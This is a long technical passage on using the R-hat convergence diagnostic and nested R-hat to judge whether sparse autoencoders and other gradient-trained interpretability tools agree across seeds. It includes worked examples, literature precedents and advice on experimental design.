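| Batch means (Vats and Knudson) | Gives a less noisy estimate of B | Low; requires a choice of batch length | Deciding when to stop long chains |
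| Rank-normalised split | Copes with heavy tails and infinite variance | Low; requires sorting the pooled draws | Default, together with the folded version |
| Folded split | Reveals differences in spread | Same as the rank-normalised version | Default; report the larger of the two values |
| Local (R-hat-infinity) | Compares the chains at every quantile | Moderate; repeats the calculation at many points and needs its own threshold | Intervals, tail probabilities or unusual shapes |
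| Multivariate (Brooks and Gelman) | Finds the weighted sum of parameters whose means disagree most | Moderate; needs a matrix inverse and more draws than parameters | A few strongly correlated parameters |
| R* | Reveals differences in the joint distribution, including correlations | Higher; trains a classifier and gives a random result | Additional check when relations between parameters matter |

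## Applying R-hat to training by gradient descent

A brief literature search found no published use of R-hat on SAEs, probes or transcoders, though it may have missed one. The closest precedents apply R-hat to statistical models fitted with the same kind of optimiser, and to neural networks whose weights come from a sampler. R-hat needs draws from a Markov chain, whereas a training run produces checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). Checkpoints can replace draws under some conditions, but W then measures something different.

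### When checkpoints behave like draws

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient of the loss from a small random batch of data and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate γ scales each step. If γ is constant, the successive weights form a Markov chain, because each update depends only on the current weights and a fresh batch. *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate* (Chee and Toulis, 2018) describes two phases of such a run. In the transient phase, the weights move towards an optimum and the influence of the starting point fades. In the stationary phase, they fluctuate in a region around the optimum.

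A loss with a single weight θ shows what determines the size of that region. Suppose the minimum is at 0 and the curvature is h, so that the true gradient is hθ, and each batch adds noise ξ with a mean of 0 and a variance of s². One update is

θ_new = θ − γ(hθ + ξ) = (1 − γh)θ − γξ

In the stationary phase, the variance v of θ is the same before and after an update. Therefore v = (1 − γh)²v + γ²s², which gives

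v = γs² / (h(2 − γh))

For small learning rates, v is roughly proportional to γ. If h and s² are both 1, v is 0.053 for γ = 0.1 and 0.0050 for γ = 0.01. The lower rate also raises the correlation between successive values from 0.9 to 0.99. By the formula for effective sample size, 1,000 steps are then equivalent to about 5 independent draws instead of 53.

Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give a similar result for any number of weights, provided that the loss is shaped like a single bowl. The average squared distance from the optimum after n steps is at most

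(1 − γμ)ⁿ × (squared distance at the start) + 2γσ²/μ

where μ is a lower limit on the curvature and σ² an upper limit on the variance of the gradient noise at the optimum. The first term is the remaining influence of the starting point, which takes a number of steps proportional to 1/γ to fade. The second is a floor that only a lower learning rate can reduce. An SAE's loss has many optima, so this theory can at best describe what happens near one of them.

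Checkpoints can replace draws if the learning rate is constant over the window being analysed, the transient phase is over, and the window is much longer than the time it takes for the run's position to become nearly independent of its earlier position. If the window is too short, its checkpoints vary less than they would over a longer one, so the within-run variance W is too small and R-hat is too large.

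Even when these conditions hold, the spread of the checkpoints doesn't generally measure statistical uncertainty. Forneron and Ng (2020), in *Inference by Stochastic Optimization*, designed an optimiser whose iterates (the parameter values after each step) have a spread that does measure it, after rescaling. They multiply each gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and their batch size must grow faster than the square root of the dataset size. With a different matrix, the average of the iterates is still a consistent estimate, but their spread is not valid for inference. In ordinary training, W depends on the learning rate and the batch size as well as on the data.

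### Why R-hat grows as the learning rate falls

In gradient descent, unlike in MCMC, W shrinks whenever the learning rate does, and many training schedules lower the rate towards zero at the end. B does not necessarily shrink with W, because the runs may have settled at different optima.

Suppose four SAE runs have mean explained variances of 0.8910, 0.8922, 0.8915 and 0.8925. (Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures.) Within each run, the checkpoints vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.0003. The average of the four means is 0.8918, so

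B = (0.0008² + 0.0004² + 0.0003² + 0.0007²) / 3 = 4.6 × 10⁻⁷

W = 0.0003² = 9 × 10⁻⁸

R-hat ≈ √(1 + B/W) ≈ 2.5

Every usual threshold rejects these runs, although the best and the worst differ by only 0.15 percentage points.

The arithmetic is right, and the runs have settled at different levels. If each run provides 20 effective checkpoints, noise in the run means contributes only W/20, or about 1% of B. But R-hat measures the difference between runs in units of optimiser noise, a scale that doesn't matter to people who use the SAEs.

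If all four runs continue with a learning rate ten times lower, the fluctuations in explained variance shrink roughly in proportion, because the loss near an optimum rises with the square of the distance from it. Their standard deviation falls to about 0.00003. As long as the differences between the runs stay the same, R-hat rises to about 23, and it grows without limit as the learning rate approaches zero. If training were noisier and the checkpoints had a standard deviation of 0.005, R-hat would be 1.009 and the same four means would pass even the 1.01 threshold.

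R-hat can be large even if all runs are near the same optimum. When the learning rate drops to zero, noise in the gradients leaves each run at a slightly different point. The final checkpoints within a run are then nearly identical, so even small differences between runs make R-hat large. Computing R-hat before the learning rate starts to fall avoids this, but the result then describes intermediate weights instead of the final ones.

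### Judging differences against a tolerance

A better denominator is the tolerance τ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. In the example, the standard deviation between runs, √B, is about 0.0007. A researcher who regards half a percentage point as unimportant sets τ = 0.005, which makes √B about 14% of τ. Lowering the learning rate no longer affects this ratio unless it changes the runs' results.

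Reporting √B and τ separately is clearer than combining them in a version of R-hat. Replacing W with τ² in R-hat would give √(1 + B/τ²) = 1.009, but the usual thresholds don't carry over. A limit of 1.01 would require √B to be less than about 14% of τ, which is strict and has no particular justification here.

The tolerance τ depends on the decision the runs are meant to support. Suppose someone trains one SAE of each of two designs and finds that their explained variances differ by 0.01. If both designs vary between seeds as in the example, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0007, or about 0.001. The gap of 0.01 is far larger than this seed noise, but a gap of 0.001 would not be. It is best to choose τ before looking at the results, because some tolerance will always make the runs pass.

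Four runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. If the run means are normally distributed, the 95% upper confidence limit for their standard deviation is 0.0020, almost three times the estimate. That is still below a tolerance of 0.005, but if the tolerance were 0.001, these four runs would not be enough to tell whether the variation is within it.

W is still useful in this approach. If √W is much smaller than τ, the choice of checkpoint within a run hardly matters. If the trend across the window is large compared with τ, training should continue. One can also choose runs that give a more informative denominator than optimiser noise.

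A tolerance on explained variance doesn't test whether runs agree in other respects, such as which features they learn. The Llama SAEs had the same design but shared just 30% of their features between runs. Individual latents have to be matched between runs before they can be monitored, because their order is arbitrary.

### R-hat on optimiser iterates

Statisticians have already used R-hat to monitor optimisers in variational inference. Variational inference replaces a posterior distribution that is hard to compute with a simpler one, often a bell curve in many dimensions, and adjusts the simpler distribution's means and variances to fit the posterior as closely as possible. A common stopping rule ends the run when the training objective, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), stops improving noticeably. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2020) showed in *Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization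 for Variational Inference* that this rule can end the run before the parameters have converged, much as a flat loss curve can mislead someone training an SAE.

They treat the iterates as a Markov chain and proceed as follows:

1. Run one or more optimisations with a constant base learning rate.
2. After every 100 steps, compute split R-hat for each parameter from the last 100 iterates.
3. Once the largest value is below 1.1, start averaging the iterates.
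4. Stop when the median Monte Carlo standard error is below a tolerance, usually 0.02, and every effective sample size is above 20.

The limit of 1.1 is looser than the 1.01 the same group recommends for MCMC. Dhaka and colleagues accept it because the window is short and they use R-hat only to decide when averaging can begin. Their theory applies to plain SGD, but their experiments use RMSProp, which rescales each step according to recent gradients. They expect such optimisers to behave like SGD as long as the updates depend only weakly on the distant past.

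On a regression model of the Boston dataset, the ELBO rule stopped after 2,100 steps and the new procedure after 5,900. The averaged estimate of the posterior means had an error of 0.008 with the ELBO rule and 0.001 with the new procedure. These experiments used a single run to make the comparison with the ELBO rule fair, so split R-hat compared only the two halves of a window.

Dhaka and colleagues fitted a small Bayesian neural network to 100 handwritten digits, a problem with several optima. With four parallel runs, the largest R-hat was 4.8, showing a disagreement that a single run couldn't have revealed. This warning was useful to them because they were interested in the parameters themselves, and averaging runs from different optima would have made little sense.

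Welandawe, Andersen and colleagues (2022) extended the method to a falling learning rate in *Robust, Automated, and Accurate Black-box Variational Inference*. They hold the rate fixed until R-hat indicates stationarity, average the iterates, halve the rate and start again. Each R-hat check therefore uses iterates from only one learning rate, and W cannot vanish partway through. Averaging helps because the typical error of a single iterate is proportional to √γ, while that of a long average is proportional to γ. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 makes a single iterate about 10 times more accurate and the average about 100 times.

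They also replaced the fixed window of 100 steps, which was too short for difficult problems. Their algorithm tries five window lengths, from 200 steps to 95% of the steps taken at the current learning rate, and keeps the one with the lowest maximum R-hat. Trying several windows makes it easier for a run to pass the check by chance, but lets the algorithm discard an early transient phase of unknown length. Welandawe and colleagues compared this check with the ELBO rule and two other stationarity tests on simulated distributions and a real dataset. The other tests sometimes triggered too early or too late, while R-hat consistently triggered when the full record suggested convergence.

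Their rule for ending the averaging is a precedent for using a practical tolerance. For the simplest family of approximations, they divide the standard error of each estimated mean by the standard deviation of the fitted distribution, and require the average of these ratios to be below a limit such as 0.1. They apply the same limit to the standard error of the logarithm of each standard deviation. They prove that if the actual errors are all within ε, and ε is below 0.5, the standard deviations have a relative error of at most 1.5ε and the means are off by at most 1.75ε standard deviations. For ε = 0.1, that is 15% and 0.175 standard deviations. The rule scales the tolerance to the uncertainty that users of the model will report, so the tolerance doesn't shrink when the optimiser becomes less noisy.

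In a more recent precedent, *A Unified and Computationally Efficient Non-Gaussian Statistical Modeling Framework*, Bolin, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit models for data with skewed or heavy-tailed noise. They start several parallel optimisations from different points and examine them at regular intervals, such as every 10 steps. R-hat on the recent checkpoints measures agreement between runs. Within each run, they check how much the parameters vary and whether a straight line fitted to a sliding window has a noticeable slope. They also sum the inner products of successive gradients, which should stay small once a run has settled.

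This is close to what an SAE check would need, since R-hat, the slope and the variation within a run can each reveal a different problem. But Bolin and colleagues give no thresholds for these checks. Their models also have named parameters, such as the skewness of the noise, so the parameters don't need to be matched between runs.

### Tests that need only one run

The use of the inner product of successive gradients to detect convergence goes back to Georg Pflug's work in the 1980s. Early in training, successive gradients tend to point the same way, so their inner product is positive. Near an optimum, it is negative on average. In the one-weight example, when θ is at the minimum, the first gradient is pure noise ξ and moves the weight to −γξ. The next gradient is on average −γhξ, so the product of the two gradients is on average −γhs².

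Chee and Toulis turned this into a test that keeps a running sum of the inner products and signals stationarity when the sum becomes negative after an initial waiting period. They use it to halve the learning rate automatically. The test needs almost no extra computation or memory, since it requires only the previous gradient. But they note that it can signal convergence while SGD is diverging. If the learning rate is so high that every step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far from it on the other side, successive gradients point in opposite directions and the sum soon becomes negative.

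Pesme and colleagues proved that the test fails on a quadratic loss even at sensible learning rates. When the learning rate of a settled run drops to a new value γ, the average inner product has an expected size of about γ, while the noise in an average over n steps is about 1/√n. The sign therefore becomes reliable only after roughly 1/γ² steps, but the run reaches its new stationary phase after roughly 1/γ. For γ = 0.001, these are about a million steps and about a thousand, ignoring constants. Until the sign becomes reliable, it is nearly random, and the test often lowers the learning rate far too early. Bolin and colleagues cite Pesme and colleagues' paper for their gradient check, even though it argues against relying on the sign of the sum.

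Pesme and colleagues propose monitoring the squared distance between the current weights and those at the start, or at the last change of learning rate. This distance tends to level off at about the same time as the distance to the optimum, which would be more informative but can't be computed because the optimum is unknown. On a log-log plot, the squared distance from the start rises with a slope between 1 and 2, then flattens. The test signals stationarity when the slope falls below a threshold such as 0.6.

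They also tried the idea on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. With a constant learning rate, its test accuracy stopped improving at around epoch 50, but the distance kept growing until about epoch 150. Lowering the learning rate at epoch 50 led to worse final accuracy. An automatic rule based on the distance lowered the rate at around epoch 140 and reached accuracy that was state of the art at the time. As with the SAEs whose decoders kept changing long after the loss had flattened, the weights provided information that was missing from the performance curve. However, in the comparison by Welandawe and colleagues, the distance rule was one of the alternatives that triggered too early or too late, so it isn't dependable everywhere.

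Neither test can show that another run would reach the same optimum. Two runs may move equally far from their starting points and level off at the same time, yet end at different optima. The one-latent SAE, which learns u or −u depending on where it starts, would pass both tests either way. Single-run tests are useful for deciding when a run is ready to compare with others, and they take little enough compute to apply to every run.

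### Bayesian neural networks: weights and predictions

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single trained value for each weight, and its predictions are averages over that distribution. MCMC can sample the weights, so R-hat applies without the problem of a vanishing W. The R-hat value still depends heavily on which quantities one monitors.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used an unusually large amount of computation to try to sample the posteriors of Bayesian neural networks accurately. They ran three chains on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and three on IMDB film reviews. The CIFAR-10 chains took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They then computed R-hat for every weight and every predicted probability on the test data. R-hat was below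 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Most weights also had low values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions of weights.

Izmailov and colleagues care mostly about predictions, because people use the network to make them. For SAEs, the equivalent would be an R-hat near 1 on reconstructions of held-out activations, but that is not enough for anyone who needs the latents to agree across runs.

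Agreement on predictions also depends on the inputs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examines the published CIFAR-10 chains and reports that the second is less robust than the other two to every type of image corruption tested. The paper also compares artificial chains, made by resampling the first chain, to show how much disagreement comes from having a limited number of draws. Their predictions agreed more than 94% of the time on all the data considered. The same kind of baseline would help with checkpoints, since some disagreement between runs comes from having few checkpoints.

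*Connecting the Dots* (2024) computes R-hat for individual weights, individual test predictions and overall performance measures such as root mean squared error. It finds that whether R-hat indicates convergence in function space depends heavily on the function chosen. An overall score can be the same for two networks that make errors on different inputs. An SAE's explained variance has the same weakness, so it makes sense to monitor reconstruction error on separate groups of texts as well.

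Allec and Ziatdinov (2025), in *Active and Transfer Learning with Partially Bayesian Neural Networks*, obtained much better agreement on weights. They first trained an ordinary network, then sampled the weights of selected layers and kept the rest frozen. Depending on the dataset, 95–99% of the sampled weights had an R-hat between 1.0 and 1.1. However, the prior distribution for each sampled weight was centred on its trained value. The chains therefore explored the region around one trained solution, and their agreement doesn't show that a second network, trained from another seed, would lead to the same weights.

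They suggest an automatic rule for laboratories that run experiments without supervision. If more than 10% of the parameters have an R-hat outside the acceptable range, the system tries a longer warm-up, different starting values or different priors, and alerts a person if the problem persists. A percentage rule is sensible when there are thousands of parameters, because some may exceed the limit by chance. But a small, important group of parameters can fail without triggering the rule, and in an SAE these could be the few latents that someone wants to use.

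### Interpretability estimates that come from sampling

Some interpretability measurements come from MCMC in the first place. One is the local learning coefficient, which describes how much freedom the weights of a trained network have to change without raising the loss much. The usual estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w*))

Here w* is the trained network's weights, L is the average loss per example, n is the number of training examples and β is a constant, often 1/log n. The average is over weights w that a sampler draws near w*, favouring those with a low loss. If the loss is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, its average excess over the minimum is d/(2nβ), so the coefficient is d/2. The coefficient is smaller if the loss is flatter than quadratic in some directions.

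R-hat applies directly to the values of L(w) from several chains. The formula for the coefficient only shifts and rescales these values, so R-hat is the same for both. W is now the variance of the loss under the distribution being sampled and doesn't go to zero as training finishes. The effective sample size gives the standard error of the average loss, and multiplying it by nβ gives the standard error of the coefficient.

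The chains normally all start at w*, so early agreement between them is little evidence that they have converged. It is worth checking that the average loss has levelled off and that longer chains give the same answer.

The second concerns the sampler, which is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step is an SGD update plus random noise with a variance of 2γ, where γ is again the learning rate. Izmailov and colleagues explain that samplers of this type are biased because they skip the step that accepts or rejects each move, and because the random batches add more noise. R-hat can't detect this bias because all the chains share it, but repeating the estimate with a smaller γ can reveal it.

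Even a precise estimate describes only one trained network, so finding out whether the coefficient depends on the seed requires training several networks and comparing their estimates. The variation within chains shows only how precise each estimate is, and a practical tolerance is again the better standard for judging the differences between networks.

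## Choosing which runs to compare

Two training runs of the same tool can differ in their starting weights, data order, training data or training settings. Each difference tests something different, and if two change at once, nobody can tell which one caused a disagreement. Training several times from each starting point, with a different data order each time, also provides a better baseline for judging disagreement than the variation within a run, which shrinks as the learning rate falls.

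### What each comparison tests

Comparing runs that use identical data but different starting weights shows whether the result depends on those weights. This is the closest counterpart to comparing MCMC chains from scattered starting points.

Comparing runs that have the same starting weights but different data orders shows how much the randomness of the batches matters, and it can matter a lot. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tests how well one run's attribution graph, an estimate of how each latent in one layer affects each latent in the next, can be rebuilt from another run's graph. When the other graph kept only the latents that were active on the input, the score (1 is perfect) dropped by 0.38 between runs with different starting weights and by 0.34 between two runs that differed only in data order. The comparison is rough because it includes just one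 pair of runs that differ only in data order.

Runs on different data samples show whether another collection of text would have given the same latents. Unlike MCMC chains, which share one target distribution, two SAEs trained on different texts have slightly different objectives, so they may disagree even if both have converged. Reshuffling the corpus can change the sample by accident. If each run trains on only the first 200 million activations, a new shuffle changes which activations those are as well as their order. Changing only the order requires fixing the set of activations before shuffling it.

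Settings such as the dictionary size or the sparsity penalty change the objective, so disagreement between runs that differ in these settings is weak evidence about convergence. Changing the optimiser or the batch size leaves the objective the same, so it can show whether a result is an artefact of the training procedure. For example, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) keeps the data, the learning rate and 20 starting seeds fixed but switches to random batches of 4,096 samples. The median best cosine similarity, one of the paper's measures of alignment, was 0.739 after the switch, compared with a peak of 0.727 before, so the original batching did not explain the low alignment.

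### What published studies changed

Most studies of SAE seeds change only the starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, used the same random seed for sampling activations in all their runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the code of Song and colleagues also gives every run the same batches. Sharing batches can save compute, because several SAEs can train on a single stream of activations from the language model.

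Fel and colleagues, who proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025, compared runs that had different data orders and encoder weights but started with identical decoders. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used a seed that controlled both the starting weights and the data sample.

| Study | Starting weights | Data |
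|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different | Same data, same order |
| Song and colleagues | Different | Same data, same order |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Different | Same data, same order |
| Fel and colleagues | Same decoder, different encoder | Different order |
| Braun and colleagues | Different | Different sample |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | Different in six runs, same in one further pair | Different order within the pair |

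Results from different rows are not directly comparable. The runs in the Fel row all used the same starting decoder, so a high agreement score there does not rule out strong dependence on the choice of decoder.

### Why the starting points must be scattered

Chains that start close together can agree before any of them has converged, so disagreement between chains indicates how far they are from the right answer only if their starting points are scattered.

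Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *Nested R̂*, make this precise for a simple case. The target is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the starting points come from a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The chains follow a Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion that drifts towards the target's mean. After a warm-up of length T,

bias = (μ₀ − μ) × e^(−T)

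D/P = σ₀² / (σ² × (e^(2T) − 1))

D is the variance between chains due to their different starting points, and P is the variance between chains that share a starting point. The squared bias and D/P both shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−2T). The bias can't be observed in practice, but the decline in D/P, which can be estimated, indicates how far the bias has fallen.

This works only if the starting points differ enough. Suppose σ is 1 and the starting points are centred 5 units from μ. At T = 1 the bias is still 1.84. If σ₀ is 0.1, D/P is 0.0016 and √(1 + D/P) is 1.001, so the chains seem to have converged. If σ₀ is 5, D/P is 3.9 and √(1 + D/P) is 2.2. But if the starting points are scattered even more widely, the chains may still disagree long after the bias has gone.

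### How SAE practice narrows the scatter

Two random decoder directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, while trained dictionaries resemble each other more than that. Several common practices make decoder directions less spread out.

One way to initialize a sparse autoencoder is to start each encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction, as Gao and colleagues did. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes the same choice and also starts all biases at zero. Five seeds then give five sets of starting directions, but the encoder and decoder directions match at the start of every run. These runs can't show whether training would reach the same result if the encoder and decoder started with different directions. A diagnostic could include a few runs that draw them separately. Those runs must still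 train properly, since disagreement with a failed run is uninformative.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026, *Aligned Training*) go further and keep the inner product of each encoder row and its decoder direction at exactly 1 throughout training. They report better agreement between seeds, which they attribute to the constraint shrinking the set of weights that training can reach. The constraint may produce better SAEs, but agreement between runs trained with it is not evidence that ordinary SAEs converge.

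Initializing the decoder from the data can reduce the differences between runs much more. An archetypal SAE builds each decoder direction as a weighted average of fixed points, usually cluster centres that the k-means algorithm finds in the activations. When every run uses the same centres, all the decoders start out identical. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of this shared start from that of the averaging constraint. They trained pairs of SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M and measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between matched directions. The distance was 0.200 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, 0.170 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.112 for ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the k-means centres, so the shared start was enough to produce the agreement without the averaging constraint.

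They also gave archetypal SAEs random starts. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from 0.88 to about 0.35, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17. These tests used one set of hyperparameters and one layer of one language model, but the plot they recommend, which tracks the distance between runs throughout training, is useful in general. It distinguishes runs that training brought together, whose distance starts high and falls, from runs that started with the same directions, whose distance starts at zero.

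Data-based starts can still differ between runs if each uses a different sample. *Combining longitudinal cohort studies to examine cardiovascular risk factor trajectories* (2025) obtains eight starting points for MCMC by fitting its model to eight different 10% samples of the data. For SAEs, one could compute the k-means centres from a new sample of activations for each start and add some random starts as a check.

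Published SAEs may also share an initialisation seed, in which case they don't count as independent runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection had the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed contributed to another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers.

### Nested R-hat

Margossian and colleagues developed nested R-hat for graphics processors, which can run thousands of short chains almost as quickly as one. Ordinary R-hat works badly with short chains because their means differ by chance even when the chains have fully converged, and running more chains does not reduce those differences. If each chain provides 10 effective draws, R-hat settles at about √(1 + 1/10) = 1.05 or higher, however long the warm-up was.

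Nested R-hat arranges the chains in K groups called superchains. The M chains in a superchain, called subchains, start at the same point and then run with different random numbers. The variance of a superchain's mean has two parts:

variance of a superchain's mean = D + P/M

D is again the part due to the starting point, measured as the variance across starting points of a chain's expected mean given its start. P is the average variance of the chain means among chains with the same start. Margossian and colleagues call D the nonstationary variance and P the persistent variance. Subchains must share a starting point so that adding more of them reduces P/M but leaves D unchanged. If each had its own, averaging would shrink D too and hide the dependence on the starting point that the diagnostic should detect.

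The calculation, which *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) also sets out as an algorithm, is as follows:

1. Compute the mean of each subchain and of each superchain.
2. Compute B, the variance of the K superchain means, dividing by K − 1.
3. In each superchain, compute the variance of the M subchain means, dividing by M − 1. Add the average variance of the draws within a subchain.
4. Average these sums over the K superchains to obtain W.
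5. Compute nested R-hat = √(1 + B/W).

With one chain per superchain, this is ordinary R-hat without the small-sample correction. With one draw per chain, the variance within a subchain counts as zero and W estimates P. Since B estimates D + P/M, the result in a large experiment is close to

nested R-hat = √(1 + 1/M + D/P)

The term 1/M remains even after perfect convergence, so the threshold must allow for it. Margossian and colleagues use √(1 + 1/M + t), where t is the largest acceptable value of D/P. With M = 128 subchains and t = 0.0001, the threshold is 1.004.

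Nested R-hat was tested on six target distributions with between 2 and 501 parameters. Each test used 2,048 chains in 16 superchains, with warm-ups of 10 to 1,000 steps and one draw per chain. Large values of nested R-hat came with large errors. When nested R-hat was below the threshold, the share of estimates with errors above the 95th percentile for converged chains was close to the expected 5%, though sometimes higher. On a target with two well-separated peaks, the chains had not converged after 1,000 steps, and nested R-hat stayed large.

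In another example, with two parameters and strongly correlated draws, 512 converged chains reached the desired accuracy after one draw each. Ordinary R-hat could stay above 1.01 even after 1,000 draws per chain, whereas nested R-hat, with four superchains of 128 chains each, was close to 1.

### When nested R-hat fails

Nested R-hat can miss a bias that all the superchains share. For the bell-curve example, Margossian and colleagues derive how much scatter prevents this. Suppose the user accepts convergence when B/W is at most δ, and wants the squared bias to be at most δ′ times the target's variance. If the initial bias is larger than that, the starting points need

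σ₀² > (δ − 1/M) × ((μ₀ − μ)² / (δ′σ²) − 1) × σ²

With M = 16, δ = 0.1, δ′ = 0.02 and starting points centred 5σ from the target, the scatter of the starting points, σ₀, must exceed about 6.8σ. The required scatter grows with the initial bias, so starting points centred nearer the target can be closer together.

For targets with several peaks, having too few starting points is often the greater danger. Suppose half of all starting points lead to one peak and half to another. Four starting points will all lead to the same peak 12.5% of the time, and eight will do so 0.8% of the time. If only a tenth of starting points lead to the second peak, 16 starting points will all miss it 19% of the time. Adding more subchains cannot help, because they begin from the same starting points as the existing ones.

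With a fixed number of chains, however, more starting points leave fewer subchains for each. In tests with 2,048 chains, 8 to 256 starting points worked reasonably well. With only two starting points, the superchains could agree by chance early on. With 1,024, each had only two subchains, and P/M made the result noisy.

### Four initialisations, four data orders each

The same design suits training runs, with each initialisation replacing a superchain's starting point and each data order replacing a subchain's random numbers. The calculation uses only the final tool from each run, which corresponds to one draw per chain. W is then the variance between tools that share their starting weights but were trained on the data in different orders. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training does not necessarily reduce this variance to zero, because runs with different data orders can still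 finish at different weights.

In MCMC, D falls to zero as the chains converge, but for SAEs it may stay large however long they are trained, because runs can settle at different optima. In that case, a high nested R-hat means that the result depends on the initialisation.

As an invented example, suppose someone trains 16 SAEs from four initialisations, with four data orders for each, and records the percentage of dead latents. The group means are 10, 12, 9 and 13, and the variance within each group is 1. The overall mean is 11, so

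B = (1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3.33

nested R-hat = √(1 + 3.33/1) = 2.1

If the initialisation made no difference, B would still be 1/4 on average, because each group mean is taken over only four runs. Nested R-hat would be about √1.25 ≈ 1.12, so the usual threshold of 1.01 can't be used here.

The F-test from the analysis of variance uses the same two variances and provides a suitable threshold:

F = M × B/W = 4 × 3.33/1 = 13.3

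If the initialisation has no effect, F follows an F distribution with K − 1 = 3 and K(M − 1) = 12 degrees of freedom, and exceeds 3.49 5% of the time. A value of 13.3 or more has a probability of about 0.0004. Since nested R-hat equals √(1 + F/M), an F of 3.49 corresponds to a nested R-hat of 1.37. The test assumes that the 16 results are independent and roughly normally distributed, with similar variances in all groups.

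Subtracting P/M from B estimates D, the variance due to initialisation. With the same numbers, D is 3.33 − 0.25 = 3.08, which is a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1 point from the data order. Someone who can tolerate differences of 5 points need not worry about either, even though the F-test gives a clear result.

It is best to use 16 different data orders. If every initialisation used the same four orders, some of the variation between orders would be common to all the groups. This shared variation would raise W without raising B, so the test would be more likely to miss an effect of the initialisation.

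Agreement between latents is measured on pairs of runs, so it needs a slightly different test. Sixteen runs form 24 pairs with the same initialisation and 96 pairs with different ones. If the initialisation has no effect, average agreement should be the same for both kinds of pair. The F-test doesn't apply because each run appears in many pairs, but one can randomly reassign the runs to groups many times and count how often the difference in average agreement is at least as large as the observed one.

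### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on what they are for. With four initialisations and four data orders for each, the F-test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of initialisation if the standard deviation due to initialisation is about 1.5 times that due to data order. It will often miss smaller effects. More initialisations also give a better estimate of the variation between runs. The 95% upper limit for the standard deviation falls from almost three times the estimate with four initialisations to 1.8 times with eight and 1.4 times with sixteen.

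Judging an individual latent takes more runs than judging an average over thousands of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated each latent's probability of reappearing in another run as the share of 95 other runs that contained a close match. These estimates averaged about 0.75. A latent with a probability of 0.75 would appear in all of three further runs 42% of the time (0.75³), so passing that test is weak evidence that it is stable. It would appear in all of ten further runs 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a latent reappears in at least 95% of runs takes at least 59 further runs, with the latent appearing in all of them.

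In these experiments, the average also combined two main groups of latents: many that reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller number that reappeared in almost none. Relatively few were in between. Three or four further runs are usually enough to tell these two groups apart, but not to classify the latents in between reliably.

Some latents remain unmatched even when more runs are compared. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. With two runs, about 58% of the latents in one had no counterpart in the other, and with all nine, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any other run. The unmatched share fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it best.

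Statistics from a single run may partly replace extra runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six such statistics to predict which latents will be stable across seeds. Given a random stable latent and a random unstable one, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. A classifier fitted to one run's dictionary worked almost as well on another's. Fitting the classifier requires several runs, so this method saves runs when someone needs to screen many similar SAEs.

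Compute often limits the number of runs. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small, using one A100 GPU. An ordinary SAE at layer 6 took 4 hours and 45 minutes, so 16 runs would take 76 hours. SAEs trained to preserve the language model's output took over 11 hours each, so 16 would take about 180 hours. Other studies report the amount of data instead. The eight runs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* used 200 million activations each, while the 96 runs by Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion each.

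For larger tools, four initialisations with two data orders each would need half as many runs as the 16-run design and still separate the two sources of variation. Shortening every run instead is riskier, because SAEs from different runs can keep growing more alike long after their loss has flattened.

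## Matching features between runs and scoring agreement

Bayesian statisticians also have to deal with arbitrary numbering. They meet it in mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups. Suppose a model has two groups with means of 0 and 5, the data determine each mean to within about 0.1, and nothing in the model determines which group is number 1. Two of four chains may call the group at 0 number 1, while the other two call it number 2. The chain means for "the mean of group 1" are then 0, 0, 5 and 5, so

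B = 4 × 2.5² / 3 = 8.33

W = 0.1² = 0.01

R-hat = √(1 + 8.33/0.01) ≈ 29

Yet the chains agree that one group is at 0 and another is at 5. Statisticians call this label switching and have two standard solutions. One is to relabel the draws before computing R-hat, for example by always assigning the number 1 to the group with the lower mean. This fails when two groups have nearly the same mean, because noise then determines the order. A more robust rule is to choose the numbering that brings each draw closest to a reference draw. The other solution is to monitor only quantities that do not depend on the numbering, such as the log-likelihood or the density the model predicts at a given value.

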